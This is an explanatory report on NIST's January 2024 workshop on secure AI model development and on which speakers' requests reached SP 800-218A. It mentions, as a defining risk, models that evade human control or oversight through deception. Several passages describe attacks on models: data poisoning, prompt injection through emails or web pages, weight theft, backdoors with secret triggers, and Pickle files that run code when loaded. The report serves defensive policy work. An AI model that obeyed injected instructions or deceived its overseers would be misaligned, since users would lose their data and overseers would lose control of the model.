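# NIST's January 2024 workshop on secure development practices for AI models

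## Why NIST held the workshop, and who took part

On January 17, 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards and guidance for government and industry, held a half-day online workshop on the secure development of AI models. According to NIST's software guidance web page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* (2025), the workshop was meant to gather input for a document President Joe Biden had ordered eleven weeks earlier. NIST published a draft on April 29, 2024 and the final version on July 26, as SP 800-218A. The document adapts NIST's existing advice on secure software to generative AI and to the most powerful general-purpose models.

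### The order

NIST held the workshop because of a clause in Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023. In that clause, Section 4.1(a)(i)(B), he instructed NIST to develop "a companion resource to the Secure Software Development Framework" that would "incorporate secure development practices for generative AI and for dual-use foundation models". Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) quote the clause as their mandate in the finished resource, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

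The executive order gave NIST 270 days to develop the resource, as Friedman (2023) reported in *Artificial intelligence executive order directs NIST to develop 'companion' resource for software security*, an article in the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity. The workshop opened 79 days after the order was signed. NIST's release notice, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), is dated July 26, 2024, the last of the 270 days.

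The clause specified which existing guidance the new resource had to accompany and which models it had to cover. It left NIST to choose the resource's form and which practices to include.

The clause covers two kinds of model. Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or other content resembling the data they learned from. "Dual-use foundation model" is the order's own legal category, defined by several conditions. The model must have learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (finding patterns in data that nobody has labeled by hand). It must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and be useful across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it would.

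The order gives three examples of such tasks, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy quoted in a submission to NIST (IAPS, 2024). They are making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control or oversight through deception. A model still falls in the category if its developer has added safeguards meant to stop users from accessing the dangerous abilities.

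The two categories overlap, so a very large language model may belong to both, but a small image generator is only generative AI. The phrase about easy modification also matters for security in the ordinary sense, because someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which largely determine its behavior) can retrain the copy without the developer's safeguards. A rule about who may access a file on a company's servers therefore directly affects the risks that the order names.

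### The framework

The Secure Software Development Framework, or SSDF, is a voluntary set of practices for building software with fewer vulnerabilities, that is, flaws that an attacker can exploit. NIST first issued it in April 2020. The edition in force at the time of the workshop was version 1.1, SP 800-218, by Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*. When NIST (2022) released it on February 4 of that year, the agency explained that few standard models of how software gets made deal with security in any detail, so that developers usually have to add it themselves. (A draft of version 1.2, NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), followed in December 2025.)

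Version 1.1 sorts its practices into four groups, each with a two-letter code:

- Prepare the Organization (PO): get people, processes and technology ready for secure development.
- Protect the Software (PS): keep every component safe from tampering and unauthorized access.
- Produce Well-Secured Software (PW): release software with as few vulnerabilities as possible.
- Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV): find the flaws that remain after release, deal with them, and stop similar ones from recurring.

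Each group contains practices, which are goals, and tasks, which are actions towards those goals. The first practice in the second group, PS.1, is to protect all forms of code from unauthorized access and tampering. The task beneath it, PS.1.1, is to store all code, including source code, executable code and configuration files written as code, on the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access that its work requires. NIST attaches optional examples of tools and methods to the tasks, and a company can satisfy PS.1.1 with any storage system that restricts access properly. NIST describes the framework as a starting point for decisions about risk and expressly not as a checklist. It also intends the numbered practices to serve as a shared vocabulary, so that when a buyer asks a supplier about PS.1.1, both understand what it refers to.

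At the workshop, NIST took the position that the framework already applied to AI. NIST's opening slides, *Secure Software Development Framework for Generative AI and for Dual Use Foundation Models*, list AI models among the kinds of software it covers. But the framework's details can be hard to apply to AI, as PS.1.1 shows. A file of model weights is not source code, and it is not obviously executable code or configuration either, though it may be the most valuable thing a developer owns. A company could follow the letter of the task and still leave its weights where any employee could copy them.

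Booth and colleagues say the wider problem is that the line between a system's code and its data is blurred. Training data may come from unknown or untrusted sources, and an attacker who tampers with the data or the weights can change what the finished system does. Because users control these systems in plain language, an ordinary-looking query can carry an attack. Some models are too complex for anyone to inspect thoroughly, so harmful code could run inside them undetected. Developers can track every version of the source code that defines a model's architecture, but the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), and no one can yet fully trace how the data and the training process produced them.

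NIST responded to problems of this kind with a community profile, which adapts the SSDF's practices and tasks to one kind of software or one group of users. A profile keeps the SSDF's numbering, so a company that already uses the SSDF can see what is new for each task. For example, the published profile for AI models keeps the original wording of PS.1.1 and adds a recommendation beside it that secure code storage also include models, model weights and the pipelines that produce them. Readers also need the SSDF itself, SP 800-218, for its examples and references on software in general.

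### The event

NIST announced the workshop on January 8, nine days before it took place (Mitchell and Friedman, 2024, *NIST announces workshop to advance secure software effort required under AI executive order*). Attendees had to register and took part online. They sent in questions through Slido, a web tool for collecting audience questions, and could also email the SSDF team. NIST recorded the workshop.

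Kevin Stine of NIST gave the introduction at 9:00 in the morning. Friedman (2024), in *NIST sees opportunity to update secure software attestation common form*, reported his remarks on what the work might mean for federal purchasing. Three sessions of an hour each followed:

- Session 1, on the challenges that large language models and generative AI pose for secure software development.
- Session 2, on the secure development of such systems.
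- Session 3, on their secure use.

All three titles refer to large language models and generative AI systems. Dual-use foundation models, the other half of NIST's mandate, appear in the workshop's title but had no session of their own.

Michael Ogata of NIST closed the morning with slides titled *Next Steps*, which listed a public draft for March 2024, comments by April and final publication in July. The draft came out about a month late, which left NIST less time to revise it before a deadline it could not move.

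### The participants

Akin, a US law firm that follows AI policy, published a short account, *NIST Hosts Workshop on Secure AI Software Development* (2024), on the day of the event. It lists eight participating organizations: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the trade association BSA, IBM, Google, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and HiddenLayer. Akin does not assign them to sessions, but the slides NIST posted give most of the names and allow a reasonable guess at who spoke when.

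Session 3 is the clearest. The first slide of Natesan Ramamurthy (2024), *Foundation Models and their Use in Software Systems*, from IBM's research division, shows the session's title. Two other presentations have nearly the same title as the session: Sharma, *NIST Secure Use of LLMs and Generative AI Systems*, by a senior security architect at Microsoft, and Beveridge (2024), *Secure Use of LLMs and Gen AI Systems*, by the vice president of engineering at HiddenLayer, a company that sells protection for AI models.

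The titles also help identify the slides from the second session. Mark Ryland, a director of security at Amazon, presented the AWS view in Ryland (2024), *Secure Development of GenAI Systems*. Google (2024) contributed slides on secure AI development at the company, which NIST filed under Mihai Maruseac's name. A third set, *Securing Large Language Model Development and Deployment*, has no person's or company's name on it. It is probably OpenAI's, because each of the other seven organizations on Akin's list has its own set, and its subject fits the second session best.

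That leaves CISA and BSA for the session on challenges, though neither organization's slides mention a session. CISA is the federal agency that helps defend government networks and critical infrastructure against cyberattack. The title slide of its presentation, *CISA Presentation for NIST Secure Software Development Workshop for Generative AI* (Spring and Stanley, 2024), names Jonathan Spring and Martin Stanley. BSA, in full BSA | The Software Alliance, lobbies governments on behalf of software companies. Its slides are titled *Cybersecurity for Generative AI* (BSA, 2024). Its speaker was Henry Young, its director of policy, according to BSA's notice of the event, *NIST Secure Software Development Framework for Generative AI*.

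SP 800-218A lists six authors, including Ogata and Stanley, who is still listed under CISA. At least one of the outside organizations that advised NIST in January therefore had someone helping to write the publication.

NIST had promised a meeting of "industry, academia, and government" in its invitation, but Akin's list includes no university or civil-society group. The list may be incomplete, since Akin wrote only that the participants "included" these eight, and it does not cover the audience, where academics could have listened and sent in questions. But NIST's opening slides also left out academia, giving the aim as bringing together AI developers, researchers and secure-software practitioners "from industry and government".

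Most of the speakers came from industry. Five of the eight organizations build AI models or sell access to them, so they had a direct interest in what NIST would recommend to model developers. HiddenLayer had a different commercial interest, since guidance that called for protecting models would help it sell its products. NIST had also said in the invitation that it wanted to support organizations that use other companies' models in their own software and services, but the list of speakers includes no hospital, bank or other organization from outside the technology industry to represent them. Several of the technology companies also use models and could speak from that experience, though a large cloud provider has far more security staff than most of its customers.

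### NIST's six questions

NIST gave the speakers questions to work from, and Beveridge reproduced them in his slides. In substance they were:

1. What changes, if any, does SSDF 1.1 need in order to accommodate generative AI and dual-use foundation models?
2. Which considerations specific to AI should the companion resource capture?
3. What else belongs in the SSDF profiles?
4. Would something other than a profile meet the order's requirement more effectively, while still giving software producers flexibility and favoring no particular technology?
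5. Which existing resources on the secure development of AI models do the speakers find most valuable?
6. What is unique about developing code for these models?

The fourth question officially left the form of the document open. NIST could have revised the SSDF, an option the first question raises, or written a separate guide to AI security. A revision would have affected every software producer that uses the framework, including the many that never train a model, and a separate guide would have given AI developers a second set of terms to learn. A profile avoids both problems, but it ties the new advice to categories that NIST drew up for conventional software.

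NIST seems to have already favored a profile, since the third question is about what else the profiles should contain and only the next is about whether there should be any. That is an inference from six lines on a slide, and NIST may just have wanted reactions to a working assumption. The questions also cover less than the program did. They are all about development, not about protecting a model once customers are using it, although NIST gave a third of the morning's sessions to secure use.

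## What the speakers asked NIST to do

None of the speakers' slides suggest that NIST should replace the SSDF, but they differ in emphasis. CISA and BSA stressed that AI models are software, so existing practice already covers much of the work. *Securing Large Language Model Development and Deployment*, an unsigned presentation that is probably OpenAI's, concentrates on the new things to steal and new kinds of harm that large models introduce. Beveridge, of HiddenLayer, was mainly worried about attacks on models that companies already run. These views are compatible, and several speakers seem to have held all three.

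### Extending existing practice

Spring and Stanley titled one of CISA's slides "Generative AI is Software". If that is right, what the government already expects of software makers also applies to AI developers, and NIST only has to add what is missing. In October 2023, CISA and 17 partner organizations had already published a document on "secure by design", the principle that manufacturers should build security into a product from the start instead of leaving customers to add it. Spring and Stanley pointed out that the document explicitly covers AI. In November, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, joined by 21 other agencies, issued guidelines for secure AI development, which Spring and Stanley presented to NIST as "a baseline for a common approach".

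CISA asked that NIST's new resource fit the advice CISA had just agreed with its foreign partners, and that the changes carry over to the form on which federal software suppliers declare that they follow secure practices. CISA's slides propose no particular practice for AI models. Consistency would help developers, because a company that received conflicting advice from two US agencies would have to choose between them.

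BSA, which represents software companies, took a similar view. Friedman (2024) reported in *BSA Policy Director Henry Young Speaks at NIST Secure Software Development Framework* that BSA's own Framework for Secure Software already contains practices that apply to generative AI. BSA also had a practical reason to prefer existing frameworks, since companies that follow them would have less to change.

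But Young's slides for BSA also list five "new gaps" in the existing frameworks: purpose, adaptability, data dependency, complexity and autonomy. The slides don't explain these terms. "Data dependency" presumably refers to the way training data shape a model's behavior, and "autonomy" to systems that act without a person approving each step. BSA wanted NIST and others to reassert risk management, which means matching precautions to the likelihood and severity of harm, and to create more guidance "as needed". Young later praised the published profile for helping organizations take a "risk-based approach", according to Friedman in *BSA Senior Director of Policy Henry Young Comments on NIST Generative AI*.

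Google made the most detailed case for applying existing software security practices to AI models, concluding that there is "no need to reinvent the wheel for security". In ordinary software, a "build" turns source code into a finished program, called an artifact. Google compared training to the build and the model to the artifact. A tampered model is as serious as a tampered program, because either can let an attacker run code on the victim's machine or leak data. The points of attack are also familiar, since someone can submit bad code, break into the system that stores the source, interfere with training, or replace the finished model on the site where others download it.

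Google's Secure AI Framework, which its slides also present, applies the same reasoning to attacks on a running system. Google's summary of the framework uses the example of SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. Organizations have years of experience with such attacks and can adapt their defenses.

Google also said the comparison is weaker in three respects: data, code, configuration and models are intertwined; developers work in rapid cycles; and someone has to establish where enormous datasets came from. The last point affects anyone who downloads a model. According to Google's slides, that person would want to know who published the model, which datasets and training code went into it, and whether anyone has swapped it for a tampered version. Users can rarely work this out from the weights, so the developer has to record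 the model's provenance during training and publish it in a form that others can check.

### New assets and new threats

*Securing Large Language Model Development and Deployment* follows the SSDF's own four groups of practices, so its presenter evidently accepted the framework as a structure. The first request, though, is for "an updated threat model", an account of who might attack a system, what they would want and how they could get it. The slides name four assets that need protection:

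- Model weights, the product of training and of a very large investment in computing.
- Algorithms, here meaning the code that instructs the computers how to train a model.
- Training data, which developers increasingly license or process in proprietary ways.
- Compute, the processing capacity itself, which is expensive and so scarce that a company cannot simply buy more.

Organizations that follow PS.1 protect code, and only the algorithms are plainly code. The other assets can also be compromised in different ways. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. Nor can the developer get the copy back. An intruder who takes over the chips may stop the developer's work without stealing any information.

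The presenter then listed ten risks. Most would be familiar to any security department, such as insider threats, breaches of confidentiality, theft of intellectual property and dependence on outside sources of data. Two of the risks, misuse of the model and disinformation, are different because the SSDF is about vulnerabilities, and a model that writes persuasive propaganda on request may be working as designed. Including them would have taken NIST beyond secure software in the usual sense and required it to consider what a model should be able to do.

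The executive order defined dual-use foundation models by the harm they could enable. Only one of the eight presentations had a heading for such models. Under it, the presenter called for robust safety models, work with outside parties, a search for unknown risks, and documented and tested security processes. Akin reported that speakers also discussed "unknown unknowns", problems that might appear only as developers build more powerful models.

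OpenAI's signed statements from the same months are similar in content to the unsigned presentation. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI*, from February 2024, covers evaluating dangerous capabilities, red teaming (having testers attack a system or provoke it into misbehaving) and synthetic media. In May, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) argued that infrastructure security would have to evolve to protect advanced AI, and proposed six measures to complement existing controls. The similarity fits the guess that OpenAI gave the presentation, but it is weak evidence, because other leading developers were also testing for dangerous capabilities and worrying about the theft of model weights.

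For models already in use, the presenter wanted developers to moderate content, monitor the model's behavior and put stronger controls around the four assets. The presenter also wanted threat modeling to continue, saying, "This process doesn't end at deployment of the models." A developer cannot foresee everything users will try, and may learn of some of a model's abilities only after release. Here too the presenter built on ordinary practice. The slide on deployment begins with standard cloud security, such as several layers of defense and a procedure for handling incidents, before covering anything specific to language models.

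### Models as an unprotected point of attack

Beveridge described machine learning as "an unsecured attack vector", a way into a company that nobody is guarding. An attacker who controls a model could use it to reach other computers on the network, install malware, steal trade secrets or personal data, or manipulate the model's answers. His slides name many types of attack, of which four matter most here:

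- Data poisoning: an attacker plants false or altered examples in the training data to change what the model learns.
- Prompt injection: an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that it follows them instead of its user's or developer's.
- Model theft: an attacker copies the weights, or imitates the model by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers.
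- Backdoored models: an attacker alters a model so that it behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in its input.

NIST was studying such attacks itself, and in the month of the workshop it published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that includes poisoning and backdoors (NIST, 2024). Two months later, in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, NIST computer scientist Vassilev (2024) distinguished these deliberate attacks from "inherent" risks such as bias, hallucinations and flaws in a model's implementation, and listed the coming SSDF companion among the documents dealing with the inherent risks. Beveridge wanted the companion to deal with attackers as well, and the finished profile does.

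Beveridge proposed two main technical defenses. The first is to scan models before anyone uses them. Model files can contain executable code, so loading a file from a stranger may start a hidden program. A scanner can look for malware and known vulnerabilities and compare the file with a known good version. But a backdoor may exist only in the weights, with no malicious code for a scanner to find, and a prompt injection does not arrive until the model is running. Beveridge therefore also asked for real-time monitoring of running models for signs of attack, and he observed that the SSDF had no such runtime controls.

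Beveridge's other request concerned the "responsibility gaps" he saw among the teams that work on AI. Data scientists train a model, an operations team runs the systems around it, and a product team decides what customers can do with it. Each team can reasonably assume that another has checked a downloaded model, so none of them checks it. More fundamentally, he thought the industry did not understand that AI needs securing or what that work would involve.

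HiddenLayer has a commercial interest because it sells both scanning and monitoring. The attacks are still real, and speakers from companies that sell other products also wanted to inspect what goes into a model. Its speaker's figures are much weaker than his account of the attacks. One slide has a forecast that "through 2022" 30% of cyberattacks on AI would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial samples (inputs designed to fool a model). That period had ended a year before the workshop, and a share of all attacks doesn't show how many there were. The same slide states, with no date, that two in five organizations had suffered an AI security or privacy breach and that one in four of these was malicious, which would mean that most of the breaches were not attacks.

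These are marketing figures, and Beveridge showed nearly the same slides in February at a workshop of the UN's International Telecommunication Union. His notes on individual SSDF tasks show more clearly what he wanted from NIST, and no other speaker's slides contain requests as specific.

In his slides, IBM's Natesan Ramamurthy separated risks that traditional data science already faced, which had well-defined measures and defenses, from risks new to generative models, which did not yet have them. He put data poisoning in the first group and prompt injection in the second. If he was right, NIST could have recommended defenses against poisoning in January 2024 that researchers had already developed, but it could have done little about prompt injection beyond telling organizations to test and monitor their systems.

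### Common themes

Akin heard three themes throughout the morning: AI security overlaps with existing security for cloud computing and "big data", it is a continuing requirement, and it requires considering whole systems. The slides from Amazon, Microsoft and IBM show how these themes apply in practice.

On the first, Ryland recommended that organizations reuse their existing policies for classifying data by sensitivity. Amazon's slides describe model weights as sensitive data "with no need for direct human access". This is stricter than starting by asking which employees should be able to open the file, because by default nobody can. Sharma likewise advised companies to label sensitive information, block it from AI systems not authorized to use it, and log everything that users and applications do. Microsoft sends proposed AI systems through a central review, with separate assessments of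 security and wider impact, before deciding whether to go ahead. It reviews them again before deployment, and only senior leaders can approve exceptions. A large company can add AI to procedures like these fairly easily, but a small one may not have a review process.

Ryland explained the technical basis for the second theme. When developers find a flaw in an ordinary program, they usually correct the code and send out a patch. A flaw in a large model may lie in its weights, and retraining the model is too expensive to do often. Ryland suggested returning to an earlier version when an update exposes a flaw, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and using "disgorgement", a set of methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Developers can then apply what they learned when they build the next model. He also wanted them to automate more of their testing, for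 instance by generating many variations of a known attack prompt. This resembles fuzz testing, in which a program feeds software many unexpected inputs to see what breaks.

Natesan Ramamurthy made the fullest argument for looking at whole systems. His example was an email program in which one language model summarizes each message and a second judges whether it is important. Ordinary code then either notifies the user or passes the message to a third model, which drafts an automatic reply. Making each model trustworthy is "necessary but not sufficient", he argued, because the parts before and after it can still make the system untrustworthy. For example, all three models might work as intended, but a mistake in the ordinary code could still send a reply to the wrong person. NIST had about six months left to finish its guidance, but he said nobody had yet studied trust in such systems rigorously.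 He said the first step was to understand the risks and develop benchmarks to measure them.

Beveridge had been concerned with teams inside one company, but a finished application may depend on separate owners of the data and the model, someone who fine-tuned the model, the application's developer and a provider of computing infrastructure. Ryland called this "shared responsibility" and wanted each layer to have its own filters. Neither Amazon's slides nor HiddenLayer's specify who should do what. IBM raised the point again in June 2024, after NIST had published its draft, asking for "a clear delineation of the roles and responsibilities" of those who develop AI models and those who deploy them (Livesay, 2024, *IBM to NIST*).

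## Which requests appear in the April 2024 draft

NIST has repeatedly credited the workshop with helping to shape its guidance. It named the workshop as a source of expertise in the April 29, 2024 draft of SP 800-218A, according to Miller (2024) in *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*. On May 7, in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, NIST (2024) asked for comments on that draft and three others it had written under the executive order. The other three covered synthetic content, international standards and the risks of generative AI, and NIST had used replies to a December 2023 request for information in writing them. For the SP 800-218A draft, the workshop was the only source NIST named in the notice.

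The final version lists four sources of expertise. Three are NIST's own publications: its research on trustworthy AI, the SSDF, and its general cybersecurity guidance. The fourth is a group of developers, researchers and security practitioners from industry and government. Booth and colleagues write that this group's expertise was "primarily captured" through the workshop.

NIST does not say in either the notice or the final version which suggestions it adopted or who made them. The only way to find out is to compare the speakers' slides with the text, and even a close match may be a coincidence. CISA could also influence the document more directly, because CISA's Martin Stanley helped write it.

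### From the draft to the final version

Booth and colleagues took comments on the April draft until June 2, which left them less than eight weeks to revise it before the final version came out on July 26. Miller quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who described NIST as underfunded and understaffed and called its completion of four drafts in six months "really quite heroic".

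In its comment, OpenPolicy (2024), a company that helps technology firms take part in policymaking, copied the April draft's entries task by task and put its own edits beneath them. Comparing this copy with the final version distinguishes much of what NIST wrote in April from what it added by July. However, the copy is second-hand and omits task PS.2.1, on verifying that a software release is genuine, so the AI-specific advice under that task can be confirmed only for the final version.

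Most of the profile is one table. Each row lists an SSDF task, its priority, any AI-specific advice, and references to related guidance. NIST gives high priority to tasks that are critically important to the security of AI model development compared with other tasks. Medium-priority tasks directly support that security, and low-priority tasks are useful but generally no more important than most. According to Miller, the April draft already had these three levels.

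The advice also varies in strength. A recommendation (R) is something an organization should do, a consideration (C) is something it should consider doing, and a note (N) only adds information. The label PO.1.2.R1, for example, means the first recommendation under task PO.1.2. A speaker's request could therefore appear as a recommendation under a critical task or as a consideration under a minor one. Even the recommendations are voluntary, since NIST expects organizations to adapt or omit entries according to their own risks.

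### Requests with a matching entry

Beveridge, of HiddenLayer, is the easiest speaker to check because he arranged his requests by SSDF task. Ryland's slides for Amazon also contain several specific suggestions. The clearest matches are as follows:

| Request at the workshop | April draft, as OpenPolicy copied it | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Cover model development, operations and data science (Beveridge) | PO.1.2.R1 and PO.2.1.R1 name all three | PO.2.1.R1 adds that other roles may belong too |
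| Store models and training data securely (Beveridge) | PS.1.1.R1, plus new tasks PS.1.2 and PS.1.3 | Adds hashes and digital signatures for weights |
| Give people no direct access to weights (Ryland) | PS.1.1.C1: consider preventing all human access | Adds PS.1.1.R4: permit only indirect access |
| Sign models (Beveridge) | Not in OpenPolicy's copy | PS.2.1.R1: provide hashes or signatures |
| Record where models came from (Beveridge, Google) | PS.3.2.R1 | Adds derived models and training pipelines |
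| Scan models for backdoors (Beveridge) | PW.7.2.R1 | Unchanged |
| Test models by attacking them (Beveridge) | PW.8.1.R1 includes red teaming | Adds use case testing |
| Include AI in vulnerability disclosure (Beveridge) | RV.1.3.R1 | Unchanged |
| Return to an earlier model after a flaw (Ryland) | RV.2.2.R2 | Asks for criteria for doing so |

The request that most closely matches the draft's wording concerns roles. Beveridge wrote "Include ML Dev, ML Ops, DatSci" beside four SSDF tasks, including PO.2.1, which covers assigning roles. NIST's recommendation for PO.2.1 lists "AI model development, AI model operations, and data science", the same three fields in the same order. Companies that build models ordinarily divide work this way, so NIST could have arrived at the list alone, but this is one of the better candidates for direct influence. NIST also added a note that organizations can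 set out their respective responsibilities in agreements.

Amazon's suggestions match the April draft nearly as well. Ryland had advised companies to reuse their existing policies for classifying data, and NIST asks them to consider this in PO.1.2.C1. NIST included his restriction on access to model weights in PS.1.1. It also took up his point about the cost of retraining in RV.2.2.R1, which recommends that organizations consider the time and expense of rebuilding a model when they decide how to respond to a flaw.

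NIST addressed secure storage partly by adding two high-priority tasks, PS.1.2 for data and PS.1.3 for model weights. It also extended PS.1.1 to cover models and their weights. Under PS.1.3, developers should keep weights separate from training data, watch for tampering, and add protections in proportion to the risk. NIST's examples include encryption, approval by more than one person, and computers with no connection to other networks. Because published weights are not confidential, NIST asks developers who release them to monitor only whether anyone has altered the files.

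A digital signature addresses the same risk for people who download a model. The developer signs the file with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether it has changed since. A signature cannot show that the model was safe when it was signed, which is one reason to also record its provenance. Under PS.3.2, NIST recommends tracking the libraries and frameworks that went into a model, but lists disclosing the origin of the training data only as a consideration.

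In the April draft, NIST recommends scanning "all AI models" for backdoors under PW.7.2, a high-priority task. The placement is odd because PW.7.2 belongs to a practice about reviewing human-readable code, and nobody can read a file of model weights in that way. Beveridge had put his request for backdoor scanning beside the same task, which may explain the placement. NIST doesn't name a method that could find a backdoor hidden in the weights.

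Some of Beveridge's notes had no visible effect on the text. He thought every item in PW.2.1, on reviewing a software design, had an equivalent for AI, but NIST added nothing there in either version. He also suggested starting from ATLAS, the nonprofit MITRE's public catalog of attacks on AI systems. OpenPolicy later made a similar suggestion for testing, but the final profile does not include ATLAS in its references.

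### The new practice on data

PW.3 is the only entirely new practice in the profile. It is meant to keep data that could harm a model's security from reaching the model during training, testing, fine-tuning or alignment (the stage at which developers adjust the model's behavior to what they intend). Conventional software needs no close equivalent because reviewers can learn most of what a program will do by reading its code, whereas a model's behavior depends heavily on its data.

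Practice PW.3 has three tasks. Under PW.3.1, the only high-priority task, developers check a dataset for poisoning, bias, tampering and homogeneity (data that is too similar) before they use it. They might search for anomalies, filter out suspect items or check facts, and NIST suggests they consider having a person examine the data too. Under PW.3.2, they record where the data came from.

Under PW.3.3, developers include adversarial samples in the training and testing data so that the model handles attacks better. NIST changed the stated aim from improving attack "detection" in April to improving "prevention" in July. It also added a recommendation to test the samples and control their use, presumably because they can do damage themselves.

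Beveridge had asked NIST to include the protection and curation of training data, and BSA had listed "data dependency" as a gap in existing frameworks. The practice covers both, but NIST had other reasons to write it. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, included training data poisoning in its 2023 list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models, and Booth and colleagues link PW.3.1 to that entry in the table's references. NIST's own report on adversarial machine learning also covers poisoning, and Apostol Vassilev co-wrote both that report and the profile, so he knew about the risk without the workshop.

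The same doubt applies to theft of model weights, which is also on OWASP's list. It applies less to the three fields of work, for which NIST cites only its general framework for managing AI risk. But NIST includes the references to help readers carry out a task, and does not present them as a record of where each idea came from.

Some of the speakers' organizations also wrote to NIST. HiddenLayer (2024) answered the December request for information on February 1, two weeks after the workshop, and OpenAI also answered it that month. NIST did not name those replies as a source for this draft, but its staff could have read them before finishing it.

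### The request to ban Pickle

Beveridge's most concrete request was a ban on "inherently insecure formats (Pickle, Cloud Pickle, etc.)". Pickle is the standard way to save an object in Python, the language used for most machine-learning software. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python runs when someone loads the file. An attacker can add an instruction to run a command, for example one that downloads malware. The victim only has to load the model, which may then work normally with no sign of the attack. Safer formats store the weights and a description of their arrangement, but no instructions to run.

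Downloading models from strangers is a practical danger. Protect AI (2025), a security company, reported that its researchers and others had found hidden attacks in thousands of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Many of these models could run any code the attacker chose as soon as a user loaded them.

Beveridge listed the proposed ban under task PW.6.2, which covers choosing and configuring the tools that build software. NIST's April draft had no AI-specific advice for that task or the neighboring PW.6.1, where OpenPolicy's copy of the draft has "None" for both. In PW.6.1.C1 of the final version, NIST only asks organizations to consider "secure model serialization mechanisms", meaning safer ways of saving a model to a file. NIST gives the task low priority and does not mention Pickle.

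NIST has not explained the choice. A ban would have been awkward in voluntary guidance meant to favor no particular technology, and many existing models were already in Pickle files. NIST could still have recommended safer formats, as it recommended encryption for weights. It did strengthen a related entry, PW.4.4.R2, on a high-priority task. In April it recommended that organizations scan and test acquired models for vulnerabilities, and in July it added "malicious content". A company that follows the final text can therefore keep using Pickle files, as long as it checks them before loading them.

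The timing weakens the case that the workshop alone produced the consideration, because NIST had Beveridge's slides for more than three months before it published a draft that lacked the consideration. HiddenLayer and Protect AI both sent comments on June 2, and either of them, or someone else, could have raised the subject. The US National Security Agency and its foreign partners later gave firmer advice, telling organizations to prefer secure file formats, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*.

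### Comments from workshop participants

At least five of the eight organizations at the workshop commented on the draft. NIST (2024) lists submissions from BSA and IBM dated May 31, and from Google, HiddenLayer and OpenAI dated June 2. BSA's comments are the easiest to compare with the final text. In a summary of them, BSA (2024) asked for three changes to SP 800-218A, and NIST revised the relevant entries in each case.

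BSA wanted NIST to change its recommendations on tracking and verifying data provenance. In April, NIST had told developers to verify the provenance of all the data they used to train and test a model. A developer who has collected text from millions of web pages may be unable to do that. In July, NIST asked for provenance only "when known" and acknowledged in a note that verification is not always possible. It also added a request that developers document which data had no known provenance.

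BSA raised provenance with NIST again in *Business Software Alliance Response to the Initial Public Draft*, its comments on version 1.2 of the SSDF. It objected to the word "share" in PS.3.2, the task on provenance data for software releases, because readers might misinterpret the word.

The change to RV.2.2 is more surprising because BSA was questioning advice that Ryland had suggested. In April, NIST had recommended being prepared to return to an earlier model. BSA asked NIST to revise that entry, and NIST replaced it with a recommendation to establish criteria and processes for when to stop using a model and go back to a previous version. This gives companies more freedom to choose another response, but they now have to decide in advance how they will choose.

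BSA's other request was about reporting security problems. It asked NIST to recognize that companies have different roles and that how they carry out the advice will depend on where they use a model. In April, NIST had recommended that organizations tell a model's users how to report problems. By July, it had added a note defining "users" as companies that build the model into their products or buy such products. The note does not fully specify who should report what, but it makes clear that a model's developer does not have to inform every member of the public who uses a chatbot.

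Three changes in the direction BSA wanted are fairly good evidence that comments influenced the final text, although other organizations may have asked for the same things. IBM had less success. Livesay reported that it had asked for a clear division of roles between developers and deployers throughout the profile. In the final version, Booth and colleagues acknowledge that several organizations may share responsibility for a model, and suggest that a buyer settle who does what by agreement. The table still has no column showing which kind of company should perform each task.

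Other revisions match suggestions from people who were not among the known speakers. M3AAWG, an industry association that fights online abuse, asked NIST in its *Comments of the Messaging Malware Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group* to frame the document around a life cycle specific to AI development. In the final version of PO.4.1, NIST recommends controls throughout "the AI development life cycle, extending beyond the traditional SDLC" (software development life cycle).

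A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents*, contains an even closer match. One participant suggested that developers document "the justification of selection of AI models", and NIST recommends keeping "documentation of the justification for AI model selection" in PS.3.1.R2 of the final version. The wording is as close as anything in Beveridge's slides, but the participant had proposed it for a different task and may never have sent it to NIST.

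## What was left out: deployed models, wider harms and federal purchasing

SP 800-218A does not meet three of the requests that speakers made at the workshop. They wanted NIST to cover deployed models and harms other than security breaches, and CISA wanted the new AI practices added to the attestation form for federal software suppliers. NIST explains the first two exclusions in the document. It could not have granted the third request alone, because the form belonged to CISA and the White House budget office.

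### Deployed models

NIST had given secure use its own session, and Beveridge had told the agency that the SSDF lacked runtime controls. The case for adding them is that a customer can lose confidential files when a model follows an instruction hidden in an email, even if the developer trained the model on clean data and guarded its weights well.

Booth and colleagues limit the final profile to AI model development, which runs from finding data through training and evaluation to building a model into other software. They exclude the deployment and operation of AI systems, and repeat this exclusion just above the table of practices. They chose this scope to be consistent with SSDF 1.1 and Executive Order 14110.

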